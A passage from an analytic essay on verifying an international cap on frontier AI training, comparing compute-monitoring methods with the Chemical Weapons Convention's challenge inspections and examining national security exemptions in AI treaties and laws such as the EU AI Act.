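- **Slowing the connections between chips.** Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send out little more than words. Operators could divide the chips into groups of about 128, with only slow links between groups, and inspectors could watch the cables with cameras. This is highly feasible within a year and requires no access to code. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and advances in distributed training could make it ineffective.
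- **Matching power use.** Inspectors would read the code once to confirm that a job was permitted and record the chips' power use and network activity. After that, they would look only for departures from the pattern. This is highly feasible within two years.
- **Repeating samples of the work.** The operator would keep detailed records of a training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it in a data centre that both sides trusted. The feasibility is medium and the lead time one to five years.
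- **Enclosing the chips.** A tamper-proof box would hold the AI chip and a second, secure processor that monitored it. The feasibility is again medium, with a lead time of two to five years.

An operator could combine these methods to show that its chips had too little unexplained time for a forbidden run. The totals would be inexact because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25, and a cheating operator might hide other work in the difference.

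Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the code need no special equipment, but in 2024 most of the equipment that would let them avoid reading it still needed years of development. A cap agreed soon would therefore be more intrusive than the same cap agreed after several years of engineering.

Delaying a cap could also make inspections more invasive. The draft treaty mostly leaves people free to run existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people used them, and that this would require more invasive checks. Models now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A cap agreed today might therefore require inspectors to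 check what people ask existing models to do, as well as what developers train.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the declared work take place as described? Did it follow the rules? Did known data centres also do undeclared work? Are there hidden clusters? Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they identify six largely independent ways of answering all four, which they call layers:

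1. **Security features in the chips** could produce signed records of what the chips did.
2. **Network taps** could copy samples of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
3. **Sensors** could measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers repeated samples of the work.
4. **Whistleblower programmes** could protect and reward employees who reported violations.
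5. **Interviews** could expose inconsistencies in employees' accounts.
6. **National intelligence agencies** could use informants, intercepted communications and hacking.

They do not estimate lead times in years. The methods that depend on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially.

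Security features built into the chips would reveal the most about what the chips are doing, but such features have a poor record against skilled attackers. An inspecting state may also distrust the companies that made the chips, and some flaws can't be repaired once a chip is made. By the paper's figures, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could work with existing chips, but precise checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

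Building a frontier model has usually involved so many people that it would be hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. A state could still confine a violation to a small, closely watched team, and as AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people will need to know. The verification methods that are ready soonest rely on people who know about the work, so they may become weaker while verification hardware is still in development.

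Interviews also intrude differently from network taps. A tap might expose a company's secrets, while an interview programme gives foreign officials regular contact with a country's leading scientists. Intelligence gathering adds the least to a treaty's intrusion on sovereignty, because it needs nobody's consent and governments already live with it, but the evidence it produces is the hardest to show to other countries.

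### Watching researchers

The draft treaty's most unusual provisions restrict research on more efficient training, new approaches to AI and better AI chips, because better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the computation they were still allowed. The treaty would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track former specialists' locations and employers, and place auditors inside selected organisations.

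Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They consider it feasible to follow many of them, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers three things that would affect verification: researchers' need for computing power, the small number of people who can advance the frontier, and the likely automation of research. The need for computing power should help inspectors, because anyone testing an idea at scale would need chips that the treaty already covered. Automation could help or hinder them, because AI agents that do research also run on chips but leave fewer human colleagues who might report a violation.

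### How intrusive each check would be

The table compares the main checks. The entries on the cap follow the draft treaty. No binding AI misuse rule exists yet, so the entries on misuse describe plausible arrangements.

| Check | Sites entered | Secrets exposed | Frequency | Can the state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse:** reports on laws | None | Almost none | Every few years | In practice, yes |
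| **Misuse:** tests of released models | None | Little that customers cannot see | At any time | Hardly, though a company can close accounts |
| **Misuse:** audits of weight security | Developers' offices and data centres | Weak points in security | Perhaps yearly | It could insist on doing the audit itself |
| **Cap:** chip register and counts | All sites with clusters above the 16-chip threshold | Location and size of computing sites | Register updated every 90 days | No |
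| **Cap:** checks on chip use | The same sites | Possibly code, data and models | Continuous | No, but sensitive sites get lighter physical access |
| **Cap:** approval of mid-sized training | The training site | All training code and data | Every run | Only by giving up the run |
| **Cap:** checks on research | Selected laboratories and companies | Research plans and researchers' whereabouts | Ongoing | Not openly, though it may supervise interviews |
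| **Cap:** challenge inspections of suspected sites | Any suspected site | Whatever the site contains | Up to 20 a year in each country | The United States and China can; others cannot |

A challenge inspection, listed in the last row, needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, while any other member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. This would leave the two countries most able to break the cap with more of their sovereignty than any other member.

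The veto also leaves a gap in verification, which the draft tries to fill with intelligence. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, and the United States and China would receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. Each would then have to decide for itself whether the other was cheating.

A state that disliked the checks could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or military strikes. These conditions go well beyond the withdrawal terms of earlier arms treaties.

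Scher and colleagues offer several precedents for the inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. But the American plants admit inspectors from their own government. The closest case between rivals is probably the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors kept permanent watch at the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles that left and scan some of them, but could not go inside the factories. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could learn its power use and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think this would not be enough. A cap would need inspectors inside, even with managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets.

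### Strict misuse rules and ordinary users

The contrast is weaker if a misuse rule is strict enough to require proof that nobody is using a model to make weapons. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors would then have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each had the required monitoring. A company that keeps its weights secret could probably show where its copies run. To show that its filters worked, it might also have to let inspectors examine samples of customers' conversations, including those of foreign customers.

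A government that wanted to enforce a misuse rule strictly for open-weight models would have to restrict downloads or monitor private computers. This would intrude on ordinary life much more than anything in the draft treaty, which exempts small clusters partly to spare hobbyists. Baker and colleagues also limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips, because checks on smaller ones could extend to consumer hardware. Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, so a strict misuse rule could affect many more people than a cap would.

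Checks through cloud companies are a middle option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between these companies and banks, since regulated activity has to pass through both. A cloud company could check its customers much as a bank does and report suspicious ones. The comparison fails for computers that people run on their own premises, because no intermediary sees them. Such checks are also fairly intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers as "relatively invasive". It gives its lowest rating for invasiveness to remote location checks, which would help to enforce a cap.

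The claim about sovereignty still largely holds, because a government would normally carry out the surveillance itself. Its citizens and companies would lose privacy, but the state would lose little authority and might gain some. A government that already censors the internet may welcome an international reason to restrict downloads. In countries with strong privacy laws, courts and voters would be a greater obstacle to a strict misuse rule than the foreign ministry. The rule would seriously infringe on the state's sovereignty only if foreign officials insisted on seeing the records.

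### Whether better hardware could replace inspectors

Proposition 2 would be much weaker if a device could confirm that a data centre had kept to the cap and reveal nothing else. Such a device would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The hard part is building one that neither side suspects the other of having rigged.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The record provides raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, but inspectors would still need other tools to establish whether the declared work was genuine and permitted. The method does not cover hidden chips, so governments would also need inspections, informants or intelligence to find undeclared clusters.

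Progress on other hardware has been slow. An earlier estimate held that secure monitoring features in chips would take two to five years to develop. When Scher and colleagues revisited it in 2025, more than a year had passed, but they knew of no significant progress and assumed that the full two to five years still lay ahead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests developing the tools for export controls first. Governments already want to know where exported chips end up, so they could find out whether the tools work before any treaty depended on them. However, China might not trust equipment that the United States had developed to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

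*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between two rival countries. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In the paper's calibration, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the countries also do matched safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring would prolong a pause by only months.

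If verification hardware takes two to five years to develop and a pause lasts two or three, governments that start work on it only after signing might not have it before the pause ends. Inspectors would need physical access until the hardware was ready, so inspections would be most intrusive in the first years of a treaty, when the two governments had the least reason to trust each other.

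## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that major powers will accept intrusive limits on themselves. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and bans members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 members, and the United States, Russia and China are among them. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit by international inspectors to any site in another member's territory, including military bases and undeclared sites. Proposition 2 predicts that states will resist such an agreement, so the convention is a hard test of that proposition.

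The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A Director-General runs it, and its members elect an Executive Council of 41 countries.

### From the request to the report

A government that suspects another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask it for an explanation. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the other government 10 days to reply. The first government can also request a challenge inspection without asking for an explanation first. Its request must name the site and the suspected violation, and include the information behind the suspicion.

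The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 votes out of 41, so abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

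The host cannot refuse, but it has some time to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the annex on verification, sets the timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The host learns which site they will visit |
| 12 hours after they land | The host starts recording all vehicles leaving the site |
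| 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the boundary |
| 108 hours | The inspectors get access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit their final report |

Much of the delay is to give the two sides time to negotiate the boundary. The accuser draws it at least 10 metres outside any building. A host that objects can propose a different line, which must still enclose the whole area requested. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the host's line becomes final. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and can search departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide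 around the boundary.

Five days can pass between the warning and the inspectors' entry. That is long enough to move documents and small items, but removing every trace of a nerve agent from a factory is much harder.

Inside the site, the host and the inspectors negotiate the terms of managed access. To protect unrelated secrets, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also restrict inspectors to a certain share of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It can invoke national security to protect secrets but not to conceal a violation.

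The final report covers how well the host cooperated as well as what the inspectors found, so excessive secrecy has diplomatic consequences for the host. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that abused it may have to pay some of the inspection's costs.

These rules also limit what a rival can learn. No citizen of the accusing or the accused country may serve on the team. The accuser can ask to send an observer, but the host may decline, and the inspection report will record the refusal. This partly addresses the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspections can expose a state to its enemies.

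The timetable would strain the OPCW. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an inspection of a large chemical complex in an imaginary country. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying there each had only ten seats per day. The OPCW also had no separate budget for the operation and would have had to cut routine inspections to pay for it.

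### How "anywhere, anytime" became managed access

The original American proposal, which Vice President George Bush presented in Geneva in 1984, had been much more demanding. It became known as "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's review of the convention's first two years, says the proposal shocked other governments. Arms control then still depended on satellites and spies, and American and Soviet inspectors had not yet made even routine visits to each other's sites. According to a U.S. Army article, the draft called for unimpeded access to any location or facility under a government's control. Read literally, this wording would have opened almost the whole Soviet economy to inspectors while sparing most private American companies.

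A government can safely demand mandatory challenge inspections while it expects the other side to refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle, and American officials had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see at American weapons plants.

Britain held practice inspections of its own sites to find out whether it could prove compliance at sensitive sites and still protect national security. A defence minister told Parliament that the government had completed six over two years (Hansard 1990). *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) describes the problems with the early ones. Inspectors had to fight for every bit of access, and when they finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious.

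The British teams then tried letting the inspectors choose which areas to enter. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could pick 20% of the visible bunkers. Some of those bunkers contained nuclear weapons, so staff covered the sensitive parts before the inspectors went in. At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors pick up to 20% of them. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but the covers and the limited choice kept the team from working out what the building was for.

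Letting inspectors choose zones freely is much better at exposing a large stockpile than a small one. If a host hid weapons in one of 40 zones and inspectors picked eight, they would have a one-in-five chance of finding them. If the host used five zones, the chance would rise to about 69%. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, therefore went too far in thinking that a free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any zone. Still, a cheating host would have to take the risk without knowing which zones the inspectors would choose.

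The British exercises also changed what officials thought was possible. Tucker records that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew several lessons from them, including that "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided."

The United States moved towards the British approach in 1991. That May, The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that Washington had not officially dropped "anywhere, anytime" inspections but showed signs of compromise. On 15 July the United States presented a new proposal, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia. When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain still supported inspections at any time and place without a right of refusal, the minister replied only that "intrusive challenge inspections" were essential (Hansard, 1991).

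The United States gave up its demand that inspectors be allowed to see everything, but the final text still gave the host state no right to refuse an inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty from a conservative American think tank, says this retreat helped to put the negotiations "on the fast track".

### Routine inspections and the destroyed stockpiles

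Challenge inspections were meant to back up a much larger system of routine declarations and inspections. Members declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires on-site inspection and monitoring instruments wherever a member stores or destroys chemical weapons.

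Governments have accepted this system on a large scale. Smithson reports that the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by mid-June 1999, including 120 at commercial plants. India's National Authority CWC (2024) lists 383 inspections of Indian industry alone by June 2024. There were usually around 20 or 25 a year, but only seven in 2020.

The destruction of weapons is a bigger achievement. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors have verified that all of it has been destroyed. Russia, which had the largest stockpile at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States, which had the second largest, finished in July 2023. Both missed the convention's original ten-year deadline and an extended deadline of April 2012. But the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals eliminated an entire declared class of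 weapons with foreign inspectors watching.

American officials were sometimes uncooperative with inspectors. Smithson describes an early visit to an American site where the inspectors had brought the wrong plug adapter. Their escorts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not be officially approved equipment. In a more serious dispute, American officials refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. They cited safety, but admitted privately that weighing the containers would show that the declared quantities were inaccurate.

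The United States had already renounced chemical weapons, and its law required the army to destroy them, so it had little to gain from obstruction. Its behaviour suggests that officials may resist foreign inspectors even when they have no military advantage to protect. Other countries copied it. Russia and South Korea repeated the American reasons for limiting the tagging and sampling of munitions almost word for word, and India objected to weighing equipment.

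### Why no government has requested a challenge inspection

No request for a challenge inspection had become public by late 2026, more than 29 years after the convention took effect. The United States and Cuba both alleged violations without asking for an inspection. By 2002, as Tucker notes, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at its Guantánamo Bay base.

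A state that suspects a violation has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It may have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. Tucker expects a successful inspection to find a pattern of discrepancies, which the accused government could dispute, rather than a stack of filled shells. An inspection that found nothing would help the accused state look innocent.

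In the disputes over Syria, governments have used methods other than challenge inspections. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but chemical attacks continued. On 14 April 2018, a week after an attack in Douma, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. The OPCW investigated attacks through fact-finding missions, and its members later suspended some of Syria's rights, as Wasil and colleagues report.

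Governments questioned Russia about suspected chemical weapons use but did not request a challenge inspection. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples collected in England. In October 2021, 45 members used the milder procedure in Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility and replied with its own questions. An inspection might not have achieved more, since a poisoning takes very little material and a small laboratory is easy to clear in five days.

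The absence of challenge inspections could also mean that the threat of one has deterred cheating. That may be true of large-scale production, which would be hard to hide, but it is less convincing for Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention. Challenge inspections also become harder to request the longer they go unused, because a first request after three decades would itself be a diplomatic crisis.

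### The American right of refusal

The United States wrote its own exceptions into law in 1998. The president can deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must also get a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause.

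The warrant is fairly easy to reconcile with the convention, which requires hosts to give as much access as their constitutional rules on searches allow. The presidential power is not easy to reconcile, because the convention lets a host cover a machine or close off a room for security reasons but not turn the inspectors away. Smithson writes that this power cancels the obligation to accept a challenge inspection anywhere in the United States.

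The same law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The ban matters because the OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories for independent analysis. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes this network as part of the verification system. Smithson reports that two other countries soon told the head of the OPCW they would adopt the same ban.

The chemical industry supported thorough inspections and was not the source of these exceptions. Congress had been considering the security risks of inspections for some time, and a Senate Intelligence Committee report on the convention has separate chapters on those risks and on forced access to American sites. The Clinton administration played down the presidential power, and some officials said that no president would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici answered that, if so, its only effect was to invite other countries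 to claim the same power.

No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no US president has had to decide whether to refuse one. The United States first proposed "anywhere" inspections but kept a legal way to refuse them. Its acceptance of them is therefore weaker evidence than the treaty text suggests. The United States did undergo routine inspections and destroy its stockpile, which is better evidence.

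### Why states accepted the convention

Chemical weapons had lost much of their military appeal by the time governments agreed to ban them. Armies used about 113,000 tons of them in the First World War and caused more than a million casualties, but Smithson recounts that planners concluded gas would not decide wars. Many of the superpowers' remaining weapons were old. The issue of the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin that carried Cooper's article reported a Soviet estimate that a quarter of the country's stockpile was obsolete.

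The Gulf War of 1991 reinforced this view. Iraq had chemical weapons and had used them before, yet the American-led coalition defeated it with conventional forces. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, gave up the demand to keep a small reserve for retaliation and promised that the United States would never use chemical weapons once the treaty took effect. The reserve had been a serious obstacle. The Christian Science Monitor reported that only the Soviet Union, among the delegations in Geneva, had supported it.

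The United States and the Soviet Union had also begun to disarm together. According to HISTORY.com's *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production* (2010), they agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stockpiles by 80%, with inspectors from both countries watching the destruction. Neither therefore had to fear that a worldwide ban would suddenly favour the other.

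Industry supported the convention because it left the chemical business largely intact. Companies could go on making fertilisers, pesticides and medicines, but had to report on certain chemicals and admit inspectors. The main American trade association helped to design the inspections and called the burden "reasonable and acceptable". The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, so companies stood to lose business if their country stayed out.

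The weapons' low military value was probably the most important of these reasons. Managed access made inspections tolerable, but the United States had little reason to accept the risks of inspection in exchange for a ban until it had decided it could do without the weapons.

### Whether chemical weapons had a substitute

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, turn this pattern into a general claim. They find no clear example of major powers agreeing to verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They discuss three apparent exceptions:

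- **The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.** Germ weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it.
- **The Outer Space Treaty of 1967.** It banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which the superpowers had largely lost interest in. It also limited deployment, not development.
- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.** It limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

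This discussion omits the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the paper's overview of governance options cites it as a precedent for international verification and the appendix mentions its "intrusive verification regime". The convention is a better test than the other three because it bans development and includes inspections.

Chemical weapons still fit the claim, because the major powers that gave them up could replace them with other weapons. A country attacked with gas could retaliate with conventional forces or, if it had them, nuclear weapons. General John Shalikashvili, then the top American military officer, told the Senate in 1994 that deterrence would rest on protective equipment and overwhelming force, not on chemical retaliation.

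Russia and the United States let inspectors watch them destroy their declared chemical stockpiles, and inspectors regularly visit commercial plants in many countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that major powers have been unwilling to accept invasive monitoring. The convention suggests that intrusive inspection alone need not prevent an agreement when the technology is replaceable.

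Whether a technology has a "ready substitute" also depends partly on what leaders believe. Until May 1991 the American government insisted that it needed chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks. It then decided that other weapons it already had would be enough. It is easy to say afterwards that whatever a state gave up must have been replaceable, so a fair test would have to make this judgment before the negotiations ended.

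The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which appears in the paper's appendix but not in its argument, is harder to reconcile with the claim. The treaty limited battleships when they were still the main measure of sea power, and the leading navies largely complied for years. They did put more effort into cruisers and other ships that the treaty restricted less, so even in this case they had a partial substitute. The claim is a reasonable warning, but there are too few cases to treat it as a general rule.

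### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has no obvious substitute. A government that stopped at today's models could hire more people or run more copies, but neither would reliably match a rival's better model. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, the major powers will resist a cap much more than they resisted the ban on chemical weapons. Their resistance may be weaker than this suggests, for two reasons. A cap would let them keep every model below the limit, whereas the convention required them to destroy all their chemical weapons. Fear of losing control could also make a stronger model less valuable, much as the danger to one's own side made biological weapons less attractive.

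Commercial incentives make the convention a less encouraging precedent for a cap on AI development. Chemical companies had little reason to sell the weapons it bans, while a cap would ban the product that leading AI developers most want to build. Developers working well below the cap might support it, but the largest companies would have far more to lose than chemical manufacturers did.

Some of the inspection methods would also fail in a data centre. Logging off computers is a standard way to protect secrets in a chemical inspection, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers. Guards at the exits could stop a lorry full of chips, but not a model being sent out over a network. An operator could also delete a model long before the 108-hour deadline for access, whereas chemicals leave residues. A challenge inspection on this timetable would therefore be useful mainly for finding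 undeclared chips, which are hard to remove unnoticed, and much less useful for proving what the chips had computed.

Random selection could work better for AI than it did for chemical weapons if inspectors arrived while a training run was under way. A large run occupies many machines at once. If it filled half of a data centre's 40 equal sections and inspectors picked eight at random, they would miss it about once in 600 tries. They would still need a way to tell what the chips in those sections were doing.

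Governments could start testing such inspections without a treaty or another country's permission. Britain developed its methods at its own nuclear sites during the negotiations. The United States or China could likewise have its own officials act as foreign inspectors at a domestic data centre to find out which secrets it could protect.

An AI treaty could easily copy the Executive Council's voting rule, but it would be hard to persuade the United States and China to accept it, because it would deny them the veto over challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty gives them. Judging by the American law of 1998, Congress might restore the right of refusal in domestic law even if a president accepted such a rule in a treaty.

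## National security exemptions in AI treaties and laws

In 1998 the United States wrote an exception into its domestic law that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not allow. Governments writing rules for AI have mostly put exceptions in the rules themselves. *Self-exemption* is a clause or practice by which states exempt their own military or security activities from a rule they impose on others. Such clauses appear in the first binding AI treaty, the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI law and the mandate of two new UN bodies. They seem to directly support Proposition 2, though some have more ordinary explanations.

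### How Article 3 of the European treaty works

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The text of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 sets out which activities the duties cover:

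- **Public authorities.** Each party must apply the treaty to them and to private actors working on their behalf.
- **Other private actors.** Each party must address the risks they create, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration.
- **National security.** A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The paragraph adds an understanding that such activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.
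- **Research.** The treaty does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **National defence.** Matters relating to it "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty.

The national security paragraph lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty to national security activities, such as those of its intelligence service. The defence paragraph excludes defence from the treaty entirely and attaches no conditions.

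In the explanatory report issued with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) interprets the national security paragraph fairly narrowly. If a system has both civilian and security uses, the treaty still covers the civilian ones. It also covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake. But the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it, so a company that builds surveillance software for a spy agency is also exempt. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, and Article 3 does not define national security.

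Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the paragraph a "blanket exemption". That is a fair description for the treaty's own duties, such as oversight and transparency requirements designed for AI. But it overstates how far the agency is exempt overall, because other human rights treaties still require its surveillance to be proportionate and have a basis in law.

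The treaty was not in force in late 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but not China or Russia. Three parties have made declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

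### The EU, South Korea and the United Nations

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". As in the treaty, this applies whether a ministry or a company does the work.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, although an army may still use it for military purposes without complying. If the army lends the system to the police or a flood rescue team, the Act covers that use. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for high-risk systems, which matter most to hospitals and police forces, are among the last to take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing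 them further.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, and lets the executive branch specify by presidential decree which AI qualifies.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, and the first dialogue was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. Neither body can bind a government, so the limit protects armed forces only from study and discussion. Governments wanted it anyway, which suggests they consider military AI a sensitive subject. The limit does not mention national security, however, so the panel could in principle study how civilian intelligence agencies use AI.

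### One model with four users

Suppose a company sells the same model to four customers in an EU country where the Council of Europe treaty is in force. A public hospital uses it to rank emergency patients, and the police use it to judge how reliable a piece of evidence is. The intelligence service uses it to search intercepted messages for foreign spies, and the army uses it to suggest targets.

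| User | Council of Europe treaty | EU AI Act | UN panel's scope | Other law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Covered | Covered, as a high-risk use | Included | Medical and data protection law |
| **Police** | Covered, unless national security is at stake | Covered, as a high-risk use | Included | Criminal procedure, human rights law |
| **Intelligence service** | Covered only if the state chooses | Not covered | Apparently included | Human rights law, national intelligence law |
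| **Army** | Not covered | Not covered | Excluded | Humanitarian law in armed conflict |

All four customers run the same software. A mistake in how the model weighs evidence could affect both the police officer and the intelligence analyst, but the AI Act would require only the police to look for it. The company would still have its own duties as a developer because it sells the model commercially.

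Police work can also become exempt partway through an investigation. If detectives investigating a warehouse fire begin to suspect foreign sabotage, their government may decide that national security is at stake, and the treaty would no longer bind the detectives. Outsiders would find it hard to challenge that decision, because the facts behind it would probably be secret.

Read literally, South Korea's exemption would not cover the army's use of the model, because the company did not develop it solely for defence. A model that the army commissioned for itself would qualify. The Korean law therefore gives the armed forces a reason to keep their models separate from commercial ones, while the EU law lets armed forces buy a commercial model and use it without following the Act.

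### What the drafting history shows

These clauses may exist because states will not bind themselves where their power is at stake, or they may exist for legal reasons. An organisation may have no authority over defence, humanitarian law may already govern armies, or military matters may not belong in a treaty about rights.

#### Defence

The legal explanation works well for the defence paragraph of the European treaty. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the paragraph's wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. The European Commission (2025) also ties the exclusion to the statute. Vladislava Stoyanova argues more broadly, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, that the treaty's scope must be understood in the context of the organisation that negotiated it. The statute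 dates from 1949, so its defence exclusion can't have been written to protect military AI.

However, governments also wrote the statute. The negotiators left defence out because they lacked authority over it, but that does not explain why governments have never given this authority to anyone else. At the UN, the General Assembly has discussed military AI separately in its disarmament work, so the panel's non-military scope looks partly like a division of labour. Those discussions have not produced binding rules either.

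#### National security

The same explanation is much weaker for national security. The European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, applies to intelligence services. It lets governments restrict some rights for national security, but they must show a court that the restriction was lawful and necessary. Negotiators could have followed that model. The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, stressed the central place of the human rights convention during the talks, in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023).

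A negotiating draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December of that year contains four competing versions of the national security clause. The final text is looser than most of them:

| Point of drafting | The four versions of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Interests protected | "Essential" national security interests in three versions | Any national security interests |
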